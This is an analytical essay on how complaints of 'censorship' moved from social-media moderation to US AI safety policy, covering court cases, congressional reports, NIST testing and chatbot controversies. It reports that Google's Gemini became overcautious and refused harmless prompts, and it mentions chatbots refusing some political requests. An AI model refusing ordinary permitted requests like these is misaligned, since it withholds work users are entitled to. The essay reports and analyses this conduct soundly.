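# How the backlash against "censorship" spread from content moderation to AI safety policy

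## Content moderation, censorship and the AI bodies drawn into the dispute

For years, Americans' arguments about online censorship centered on which posts Facebook, YouTube or Twitter took down and whether federal officials influenced those decisions. The dispute spread to artificial intelligence in 2024. Starting with a House committee report that December, members of Congress and then the second Trump administration have described AI risk guidance, model testing and companies' own safety rules as ways to suppress lawful speech. The vocabulary and most of the relevant law come from the earlier dispute over social media.

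Content moderation is a company's choice of which content to remove, demote, label or, in the case of an AI product, refuse to produce. Every large platform does it, if only because of volume. Facebook's users share more than 100 billion messages a day, the Supreme Court noted in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), and software has to rank them before anyone can read them. The department that writes and enforces the rules is usually called trust and safety. Its staff deal with fraud, child abuse and terrorist recruitment as well as misinformation, which means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them means to deceive. Most misinformation is lawful in the United States because the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, so rules against it draw complaints of censorship that rules against fraud seldom do.

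### How work against misinformation came to be called a "censorship-industrial complex"

During the pandemic and the 2020 election, federal officials spoke regularly with the platforms about false claims. The White House pressed for more action on vaccines, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts. In 2020, research groups at Stanford and the University of Washington set up the Election Integrity Partnership with the analysis firm Graphika and a laboratory of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Its analysts tracked false claims about voting, took reports from election officials and others, and passed some posts on to the platforms. Critics say the partnership let federal officials use academics as intermediaries to get lawful speech suppressed. Defenders say it had no power over any post, and that the platforms applied their own rules and took no action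 on most of the posts it flagged.

The journalists Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, who had reported on Twitter's internal documents, took the phrase "censorship-industrial complex" to a House subcommittee in March 2023. The phrase became the title of a staff report that the House Judiciary Committee announced in *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024). After reviewing tens of thousands of emails and other documents, the committee's staff concluded that White House pressure had led Facebook, YouTube and Amazon to change their moderation policies by the end of 2021, and that the pressure had extended to true information, satire and books. They added that the White House had leverage because the companies had other business before the administration. These are serious findings about officials and companies, but they are much weaker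 evidence about the universities and nonprofits that the phrase also covers.

### Government coercion and private editorial choice

The First Amendment restrains the government, so a newspaper may turn down an article, and a platform may delete a post, without violating anyone's constitutional rights. The difficulty starts when an official informally pressures the company, which lawyers call jawboning. If the company gives in, the decision may really have been the government's.

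The Supreme Court set the basic rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission with no power to punish anyone had sent a distributor notices listing publications it had blacklisted. The distributor reasonably took the notices as threats, and the Court held that its compliance was not voluntary. The Court returned to the issue in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). While she was New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that her department would take less interest in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

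Under *Vullo*, a plaintiff has to describe conduct that a reasonable person could understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's authority, the wording of the communication and how the recipient reacted. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Some of the insurance was illegal, but that did not help Vullo, because a regulator can use even a good legal case for a forbidden purpose. Officials can still criticise speech and try to persuade others to drop it.

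In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court was asked to apply this line to social media. Missouri, Louisiana and five users had sued dozens of federal officials and agencies over the suppression of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A district judge ordered the government to stop pressing the platforms, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld much of that order. The Supreme Court reversed it six to three without deciding that question, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the concrete personal stake needed to sue in federal court. Since they wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to an official they had sued.

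In Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue over federal officials' contacts with social media platforms. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that the platforms had their own incentives to moderate, often used their own judgment, and had begun to suppress the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before officials' disputed communications with them started. Of the plaintiffs, the healthcare activist Jill Hines had the best evidence of past harm, but the contacts between officials and platforms had largely died down by the time she sued in 2022.

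The question of whether anyone had coerced the platforms therefore remained open, but people on both sides have written as if it were settled. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory*, credited Barrett with debunking a conspiracy theory about officials, platforms and academics. Yet the majority accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation choices. In his *Murthy* dissent, Justice Alito (2024) had no doubt that officials had coerced the platforms. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA 2024), whose lawyers represented several of the plaintiffs, called the ruling "troubling" and described the suit as a case against the "Censorship Industrial Complex".

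The litigation ended in a settlement. By 2025 the defendants answered to a president who agreed with the plaintiffs, and on 23 March 2026 the two sides signed the *Consent Decree*, which a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana then approved, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden Consent Decree*. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to get protected speech removed or made less visible, and they may not direct or veto the platforms' moderation decisions. The ban protects only the plaintiffs' posts. The agencies may still send the platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat.

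The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* presented the consent decree in *Murthy v. Missouri* as a defeat for the Biden administration's "censorship regime". Renée DiResta objected in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (2026) that no court had found that such a regime existed. DiResta is an interested party, having worked at the Stanford group that helped to run the Election Integrity Partnership, but the decree supports her on this point because the parties agreed that nobody should read it as evidence or as an admission. Her claim that it preserves the agencies' right "to do what they actually did" is weaker, because the courts never decided what the agencies did or whether it amounted to coercion.

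Two more settlements followed. In April 2026 the State Department settled with *The Daily Wire* and other plaintiffs, who had sued over the department's support for firms that rate the reliability of news outlets. According to DiResta, the settlement bars the department until January 2036 from funding, promoting or helping to develop tools intended to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. These terms extend well beyond threats to platforms, to grants and software. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in *Berenson v. Biden*, another suit over alleged pressure on social media companies.

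*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned the opposite complaint, that the platforms were the censors. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to limit moderation by large platforms. Texas forbade them to "censor" users on the basis of viewpoint, and defined the word to cover blocking, banning, removing, demonetising and making posts less visible. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full reach of either law. A majority also gave those courts guidance that the First Amendment protects choosing and ranking posts for a main feed as editorial activity, much like a newspaper editor's. Justice Kagan wrote that settling the proper mix of private opinion is "no job for government", and that a state may not override platforms' choices to "un-bias" speech it considers politically slanted.

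The scope of that protection is disputed. McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) that the opinion mainly covers the enforcement of a platform's content and community guidelines. On this reading, a company would carry a heavy burden in defending other kinds of curation.

### Where a language model's answers take shape

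A chatbot's developers influence what it writes at several points, and critics can call each of these interventions "censorship," even though the chatbot has no posts by other people to take down.

Developers first influence a language model's output through its training data. They train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and by choosing and filtering that text they affect which facts and arguments the model can reproduce. The complaint at this stage is about omission, because users cannot see which sources the developers left out.

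A model fresh from this training is of little practical use. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions, take turns in a conversation, keep a certain tone and decline some requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Critics object, with some reason, that the preferences of raters and managers become the model's politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their *Comments* (2026) to the Federal Trade Commission, quote a study in which David Rozado and Philip Tetlock say that even a representative cross-section of raters would tend to reproduce the biases of its own society and time.

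After training, a company can steer a model with system instructions, which are text placed ahead of the user's first message. These are easy to change, and the company can use a single sentence to tell the model to avoid a subject or favour one side of it. Many companies also run output filters, separate programs that check a draft answer and block it if it breaks a rule. This is the closest thing in AI to deleting a post, because the text exists but the user never sees it. A filter that blocks political opinions works in the same way as one that blocks recipes for nerve gas, so people who distrust political filters have some reason to ask who controls the safety filters.

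Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that a company cannot avoid the censorship complaint by leaving its model alone, because every stage of development involves human choices and no "unaltered" model exists to go back to. They grant that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but they deny that "accuracy" means much as a description of a model's overall behaviour. The three groups were writing to oppose a government proposal, and their technical point does not settle the political question. If choices are unavoidable, it matters a good deal who makes them. The groups themselves call concentration in the AI industry a genuine concern, and they propose competition law as the remedy.

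They also maintain that *Moody* protects these choices, and that users have their own First Amendment right to receive what a model produces. Both claims extend the case law. *Moody* was about feeds made up of other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes its text. If McBrien's narrower reading is right, a refusal under a company's published usage policy would probably have a better claim to protection than an accidental slant from the training data. The majority in *Murthy* recognised a listener's injury only where the listener has a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A user whose question a chatbot refuses is closer to the source than a person scrolling through a feed, but it is not at all clear who the "speaker" would be in that exchange.

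### The AI bodies and the first steps of the second Trump administration

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It added a Generative AI Profile, which discusses misinformation, in July 2024. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for serious dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The American institute is part of NIST and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither NIST nor CAISI is a regulator, so a charge of censorship against them has to rest on indirect influence, as the charge against the Election Integrity Partnership did.

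On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed the order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). In it, he accused the Biden administration of censoring Americans by pressuring social media companies "under the guise" of fighting misinformation. He barred federal staff from any conduct that would "unconstitutionally abridge" a citizen's speech, and barred the use of federal money for it. The Constitution already forbade such conduct, so the order's main practical provision was its instruction to the Attorney General to investigate the previous four years and recommend remedies. Experts quoted in WBHM's *A White House order claims to end 'censorship.' What does that mean?* feared that the administration would use the order to punish civil servants and researchers who study propaganda online. The order does not mention AI.

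Three days later Trump signed a second order, on AI. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" without defining either term (Federal Register, 2025). It also told his advisers to review all agency actions taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had already revoked. They were to have agencies suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. The review included NIST's work because the Generative AI Profile had been produced under the 2023 order.

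The two orders reflect different views of the government's role. In the first, Trump promised to keep officials out of private decisions about speech. In the second, the phrase about ideological bias expresses a federal preference about the output of private products. The phrase placed no duty on any company, and a president may state preferences. Had he made it binding on private developers, it would have conflicted with the passage in *Moody* about "un-biasing" private speech.

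Vice President JD Vance criticized censorship through AI and on online platforms in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* described it as his first international address. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promised that American AI would stay free from ideological bias and never become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He then attacked the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, for its rules on taking down content and "policing so-called misinformation". Vance did accept some safety rules, but he said that protecting a child from a predator online was quite different from keeping an adult from "an opinion that the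 government thinks is misinformation".

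## The House Judiciary Committee's argument that AI safety rules are censorship

On 18 December 2024, eight weeks before Vance's speech in Paris, Republican majority staff on the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. They applied the case Republicans had built against social media moderation to AI guidance, model testing and company promises. The day before, House members of both parties had released a broader, 253-page report of findings and recommendations on AI. Iyer and Hendrix (2024) collected responses to it in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*.

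The committee's staff start from the claim that Biden's officials coerced social media companies into removing lawful speech. They argue that the terms AI guidance relies on, such as "harmful bias" and "misinformation", are so vague that officials could use them against political opponents. In their view, companies cannot safely ignore guidance that the government calls voluntary, because the government can punish them in other ways. The staff conclude that if officials also test models before release, the government becomes a gatekeeper for speech.

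The staff describe two threats. Governments could use AI to find and suppress people's posts far faster than human moderators can. Governments could also press developers to build models that slant their answers or refuse lawful requests, so that the censorship is built into the model. As evidence for the second threat, the staff cite a sequence of events that they treat as one campaign.

| Date | Event | Force on companies |
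|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI RMF | Voluntary guidance |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, make safety commitments to the White House | Public promises, including outside testing before release |
| October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order on AI | Instructions to agencies, plus a reporting duty for developers of the most powerful models |
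| November 2023 | The US and UK governments announce AI safety institutes | No power to block a model |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US institute | Access for the institute before and after release, without a veto |

The staff recommended that Congress keep the government out of private decisions about algorithms and training data that concern misinformation or bias, stop funding research related to censorship, and end work with foreign bodies on AI rules that would restrict Americans' lawful speech. They also recommended avoiding needless AI regulation, arguing that regulation gives officials leverage. This last recommendation is the broadest, since almost any agency with authority over AI companies would have some leverage over them.

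The committee followed the report with letters to AI companies in March 2025, and Republicans were still citing it in the summer of 2026. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026) repeated the report's charge that AI companies had "raced to comply with the government's directives". Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, had served on the Judiciary subcommittee that investigated the "weaponization" of the federal government.

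### Federal grants for AI moderation tools

In a February 2024 report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, the subcommittee had already warned about governments using AI to censor. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter at the Daily Caller News Foundation, told the subcommittee on 6 February that the NSF gave 12 teams $750,000 each in 2021 for work on trust in online communication, and later gave six of them another $5 million each (House Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024). These grants total $39 million, consistent with the figure of nearly $40 million that The Washington Times (2024) took from the subcommittee's report.

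Some of the documents were embarrassing. A University of Michigan team was building WiseDex, a tool to help platforms judge misleading posts, and told the NSF that the tool would let platforms hand off "the difficult responsibility of censorship". A proposal from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed military families, older adults and rural communities among the people who needed help against misinformation. Several members took this as contempt for their voters. After Richardson began asking questions, NSF staff drew up a media strategy that stressed that the projects were "pro-democracy". They also considered taking videos about the projects off YouTube.

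The NSF's director told senators that the agency did not engage in censorship or regulate content, according to Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*. That denial doesn't fully answer the charge, since an agency can fund censorship tools without using them. But the critics showed only what the researchers hoped to build and how they pitched it. They did not show that anyone had used one of these tools to remove a lawful post. At the hearing, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed the journalist Lee Fang to agree that the grants had abridged free speech. Fang, one of the majority's own witnesses, would say only that such use would be censorship "if there is evidence" of it.

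The second Trump administration acted on the accusation anyway. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reports that the NSF, the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health ended research grants, claiming that such work had led to the censorship of conservatives, although there was no evidence that any of the studies had. The cancelled projects included research on evading censors in China and a tool for detecting videos and photographs faked with AI.

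### Pressure on the platforms as a precedent

The committee cited emails as evidence that officials had coerced social media companies. At the February hearing, Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, read an internal Amazon message in which an employee wondered whether the administration was "asking us to remove books" or was more concerned about search results. Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, said that the committee had interviewed more than 30 witnesses and that every one had denied any coercion, pressure or threat. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, responded by citing a White House official's late-evening demand that Twitter take down a parody of the president's granddaughter.

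Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "coercion". Jordan told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that Facebook and YouTube gave in because they needed good relations with the White House on other policies, and added, "We call that coercion." Under the stricter test in *Vullo*, a company's wish to stay on good terms with officials is not enough without a threat.

The companies' own accounts support both sides. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* reprints 2024 statements in which Meta and Google told Senate investigators that their moderation decisions were their own. Both companies had an obvious interest in saying so. The document also cites an August 2024 news report in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the Biden administration had pressured the company over COVID-19 content.

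There is good evidence that the White House pressed the platforms hard, and whether this was coercion is still legally unsettled. That is a reason to watch what officials ask of AI developers, but it is not evidence that NIST, which had no part in those emails, was doing the same thing.

### Vague terms and voluntary rules

The complaint about vague language is stronger. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, used the word "malinformation" for factual material taken out of context to mislead or harm. Under that definition, a true statement can count as malinformation, and an official has to judge the speaker's purpose. Officials and their contractors have also been wrong about facts. Fang testified that NewsGuard, a news-rating firm with a Pentagon contract, treated reports that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that the FBI, the Energy Department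 and the CIA have since come to consider that origin likely.

"Harmful bias" poses a different problem because it can mean either discrimination or a slanted opinion. An auditor can measure the bias in a hiring program that marks down women's applications, and discrimination law may forbid it. A chatbot that favors one side on affirmative action is also biased, but the harm is in the opinion it expresses. Biden's executive order defined red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, to include searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". NIST's Generative AI Profile listed hateful content and misinformation as risks. An official who wanted to discourage an opinion could have cited this language as support, whether or not it was written for that purpose.

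The same objection applies to Republicans. Trump's order of January 2025 asked for AI free from "ideological bias" but also left that term undefined. Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, had told the February hearing that Democrats would see the problem immediately once a Republican administration tried the same thing.

Vague guidance does limited damage if companies are free to ignore it, so it matters a good deal whether they were. The staff are right that calling the guidance "voluntary" does not settle this. The Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* had no power to punish anyone, but its notices were still unconstitutional. AI companies need federal contracts, export permissions and merger approvals, and they know that officials remember who cooperated. Biden's order also went beyond advice by telling the Commerce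 Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests. The department proposed a rule to do so in September 2024.

But a government has leverage over any large company it deals with, and if that alone proved coercion, no agency could publish a recommendation. The notices in *Bantam Books* singled out particular publications, whereas the AI RMF doesn't name any speaker or opinion, and companies that declined to use it faced no stated penalty.

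Senate investigators tried to close this gap in their later report, writing that the Biden administration "required" companies that had made the 2023 commitments to undergo testing under a NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). They cite NIST's announcement of its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, a White House fact sheet on voluntary commitments and a draft plan for a pilot project, but they quote no threat. A message warning a company of consequences for refusing, like the remarks Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's, would strengthen their case.

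### The Gemini images

Google's Gemini chatbot was the best-known example of an AI product with a political slant. In early February 2024, Google let it generate images of people. Users soon posted images it had made of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, and complained that it refused to depict white people. Google switched the feature off within about three weeks of launching it.

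Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the product to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan attributed the tuning to the company's wish to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, which had produced violent or sexually explicit pictures, and did not mention the government.

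The House staff suggest that federal pressure "may have" played a part. Two events in their sequence came early enough to have contributed. Google made its commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Biden signed his order that October. The rest came too late. NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024, five months after the pictures appeared, and the testing agreements that August were with OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Google.

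Google also had its own reasons. Image generators that drew nearly every doctor as a white man had embarrassed companies before, and a firm with customers on every continent would want to avoid that without prompting from Washington. As with the platforms in *Murthy*, a critic has to show that the government's request caused the company's behavior. Raghavan's account is not conclusive, because Google would probably not have publicized a federal role. Still, "may have" states only a possibility, and establishing it would take evidence like the Amazon email about books. The episode does show that a private company can distort a widely used product through careless tuning.

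The Gemini episode also complicates the case against testing. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "robust evals and red-teaming" as part of the remedy. An evaluator who had asked Gemini for a few hundred historical scenes before the launch would probably have caught the fault. People who worry about political bias in AI need somebody to test for it, and their real objection is to the government doing the testing or deciding what counts as a failure.

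### Model testing and the fear of a gatekeeper

In 2024, the US institute could examine a language model under its agreements and send the developer its findings, but the developer could release the model regardless. The comparison to a gatekeeper would be fair if a federal office could hold back a model because it disliked the model's answers on immigration or vaccines. Such a power would resemble the licensing of printing presses by English governments, and American courts have long been especially hostile to rules that make a speaker get official approval before publishing.

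That answer is less reassuring if the institute's role grows, and the House staff were warning as much about where testing might lead as about what had already happened. A company that has shown its model to the government may find it awkward to ignore what the government tells it. The worry applies under either party, since the Trump administration was itself testing new models in 2026.

The censorship argument applies poorly to tests for dangerous capabilities, however. Such tests may check whether a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, or find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. The results do not depend on anyone's politics. A request for a synthesis route poses the same risk whether it comes from a socialist or a libertarian, and a developer who blocks both is not taking sides between them. A government order to suppress technical instructions could still raise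 a First Amendment question, since some of those instructions are lawful speech, but the question would concern dangerous information rather than the viewpoint discrimination that the House staff describe.

The Senate investigators come close to conceding this. They contrast the Biden administration's broad definition of red-teaming with the traditional kind, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and they direct their criticism at the addition of discrimination, bias and misinformation. On that view, testing cyber capability is the uncontroversial part of the work. But Biden's order put both kinds of test under one definition and gave much of the work to one agency, so critics could attack all of the testing by quoting the parts about speech.

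### Lukianoff's case for decentralised AI

Lukianoff made a better argument than the House staff did, and it relies on fewer disputed facts. In his written statement, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* (2024), he treats free speech as a method for finding things out. He says that knowledge is hard to come by, and that people approach it through a decentralised process of testing claims and discarding false ones. Even wrong or useless statements have some value in that process. In his view, AI could speed it up as the printing press did, provided nobody controls what people may ask.

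He fears a "regulatory panic" that would let a small number of people decide which ideas and questions AI may handle "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment.'" Heavy regulation favours companies that can afford to comply, so a few firms would dominate with the government's backing. If those firms shared the same biases, their models would produce a mass of supposedly official facts that nobody could trust. The government might never have to order a company to suppress anything, because reducing the number of independent sources would be enough.

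This reasoning holds up whatever one thinks of *Murthy*, because it does not require that anyone coerced Facebook or acted in bad faith. Lukianoff told the hearing that parts of Biden's order were good, but that he was concerned by how readily it treated hate speech as something to regulate. In 23 years of defending students and professors, he had seen how broadly such terms can be applied. He said universities had punished people simply for reading about racism.

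Lukianoff's evidence of bias in existing models was thinner. FIRE had asked ChatGPT for poems on why each member of the subcommittee was the best politician in the country, and he reported that it refused only for Republicans, including Jordan. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, responded by entering into the record ChatGPT poems praising Jordan and at least nine of his Republican colleagues. Lukianoff said that he had screenshots, and that the inconsistency itself favoured one party. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so a single refusal or poem proves little. Settling the matter would require repeating identical requests many times and counting the results. If there was a bias, the alleged censor was OpenAI, a private company, which is why Lukianoff's remedy was more competition.

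Norman Eisen of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, replied that the First Amendment lets the government tell AI providers its views about safety and pay for research on AI. His legal point is sound, since *Vullo* leaves officials free to persuade. But it does not answer the argument about concentration, because rules can be constitutional and still be too expensive for all but the largest companies.

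Some safety measures concentrate the industry more than others. The 2024 testing agreements applied to two of the richest AI developers in the world and placed no burden on start-ups or university laboratories. A general licensing system would burden these smaller developers too, so Lukianoff's argument is much stronger against licensing than against testing a handful of the most capable models.

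People also disagree about what kind of danger AI poses. Lukianoff testified that decentralised development gives people the best chance against "even Skynet", the murderous computer system of the *Terminator* films. His argument is persuasive about ideas, because a good source can correct a false belief spread by a bad one, but he said very little about weapons. If one careless developer releases instructions for a biological weapon, a hundred careful developers cannot undo the release. People who think that models mainly spread ideas will therefore want many independent developers and few rules, while those who expect models to provide dangerous abilities will want somebody to check them before release.

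### CISA as a warning against new AI agencies

The Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, offered a different reason for distrusting AI safety bodies, which is that agencies drift from their missions. The committee released its report on CISA in the last days of September or the start of October 2025. The footnotes cite web pages visited on 26 September, and a speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Republicans Hold Social Media Jawboning Hearing* said in October that the report had come out the week before.

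Congress voted unanimously in 2018 to create CISA to protect federal networks and infrastructure such as power grids. By the 2020 election, its staff were also forwarding reports of false posts about voting to the platforms, a practice called "switchboarding". The committee found no law that authorised this, and says that CISA did not distinguish foreign propaganda from Americans' speech. Fang had told the House that CISA, acting on an inaccurate tip, asked Twitter to restrict a *New York Times* reporter's post about a delayed vote count in Wisconsin, and that Twitter made the post nearly invisible.

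Techdirt, a technology news site, objected that the conduct had begun under Trump, who signed the law that created CISA and was president during the 2020 election. That is a fair criticism of the report's subtitle, which blames the Biden administration for turning CISA into "the Thought Police". If anything, it strengthens the warning about drift, because the case for clear legal limits is stronger when an agency strays under presidents of both parties. Techdirt goes too far in treating *Murthy* as proof that the accusations were false, because that ruling was about standing.

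The committee relies mostly on conjecture to extend its argument from CISA to AI. It writes that it was "likely a matter of time" before the Biden administration restricted what models could produce. Under a heading about plans to "Censor AI", it presents two memos in which the top lawyer at the Department of Homeland Security set up a group to coordinate legal advice on new technology. The committee complains that the first memo did not mention the First Amendment, but that omission falls far short of showing a plan to censor AI. The committee also cites a Berkeley project that received federal computing resources to study how well language models measure things like income inequality in texts, which is ordinary social science.

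The two also differ in practice, because a person whose post CISA forwarded stood to lose an audience, while no particular person does when an institute tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks. The comparison would be closer if the institute graded answers on elections or vaccines, but a legal limit on its mission could prevent that.

The committee's recommendations are milder than its language. It asks Congress to make agencies disclose their contacts with private companies about speech, restrict officials' influence over moderation and give platforms a way to report jawboning. It also says that, before considering any new AI regulation, Congress should pass safeguards to stop CAISI and other federal AI programmes from curtailing speech. None of these measures would abolish CAISI or end its work on weapons and cyberattacks. In a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz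 Investigation Reveals How the Biden Administration Weaponized CISA to Police Speech*, Cruz listed the Federal Communications Commission, CISA and the Biden White House as censors he had fought. He said Democrats' renewed interest in the First Amendment made him slightly more optimistic about a law.

Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act is narrower and would let Americans sue federal employees who use AI to violate their speech rights, the danger described in the February 2024 report. Only someone whose speech was harmed could sue, and testing whether a model can design a pathogen would seldom harm anyone's speech.

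## Investigations of AI companies' content policies by Congress and state attorneys general

In a December 2024 report, the House Judiciary Committee's staff suggested, but could not prove, that federal pressure had shaped products like Gemini. On 13 March 2025, Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, asked sixteen technology companies for records that might prove it. That July, Missouri's attorney general made demands of four of the same companies. He complained about how their chatbots rated President Trump, but did not claim that any federal official was responsible.

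### Jordan's letters to sixteen companies

Jordan wrote to Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he said he wanted to learn how far the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded" with AI companies, so that Congress could write laws to protect civil liberties.

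Jordan asked for records from 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, the request covered anything about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's inputs or outputs, and extended to training datasets and algorithms. Jordan wanted the companies' communications with the Biden administration, as well as any internal messages or discussions with third parties about those communications.

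The period starts a year before Biden took office and almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ends on the day Trump returned to the White House. That end date makes sense for an inquiry into Biden, but it excludes any pressure from the new administration. Trump signed his order calling for AI free from "ideological bias" three days later.

Engadget found it odd that Jordan had written to companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, which do not run speech platforms. He probably chose them because they had signed the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments. His sixteen recipients are the same sixteen companies that signed between July 2023 and July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had not signed, and Jordan did not write to it.

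Musk was advising Trump at the time, so the omission looked like favouritism. Jordan also knew of complaints about Grok. In August 2024 Steve Simon of Minnesota and other secretaries of state had urged Musk to stop the chatbot spreading false election information, and House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) had written to Jordan about it. But that complaint concerned Grok's errors, whereas Jordan was asking about federal pressure. He also did not exempt Musk's companies from his other inquiries. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) lists X Corp., which runs Musk's social network, among eight companies that received demands about foreign censorship.

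The House Judiciary Committee's sixteen AI letters were requests for information, though Engadget and other outlets called them subpoenas. *Letters*, the committee's index of its correspondence, lists each of the sixteen as a letter "for information" and uses "Subpoena to" for the foreign-censorship demands of two weeks earlier. A company can ignore a letter without breaking the law, but Congress can hold it in contempt for defying a subpoena.

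A letter can still lead to a subpoena. In December 2025, for example, the committee wrote to eight health insurers about fraud, and eight weeks later it wrote to them again about subpoenas. The index, which runs to 22 July 2026, lists no similar follow-up to the sixteen AI letters. There is no public record of what the companies handed over in response, or of any finding the committee drew from it.

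The House Judiciary Committee has said more about its separate inquiry into foreign regulators. *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that technology companies produced thousands of internal documents under the subpoenas in that inquiry. The committee's silence about the AI letters could mean that the companies had little to hand over, that they didn't cooperate, or that Jordan's staff moved on to other things. Sixteen months after Jordan sent the letters, the public case that Biden's officials coerced AI developers was no stronger than it had been in December 2024.

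### Missouri's demands over a ranking of presidents

The Missouri inquiry began with a one-question test of chatbots by MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center. On 23 June 2025 its researchers asked six chatbots to "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI ranked Trump last, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek ranked him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

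Some of the answers were poor. Meta AI ranked Biden first while stating that its search results contained no direct information about his stance on antisemitism. It marked Trump down for "overreach", citing his threat to Harvard's tax-exempt status over allegations of antisemitism on campus. A user could fairly complain about that answer without believing that Meta had designed its chatbot to be biased against Trump.

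The test was too small to show a pattern of bias, since the researchers describe asking each chatbot one question and do not mention repeating it. Four of the six chatbots could also draw on web searches, while DeepSeek answered without searching.

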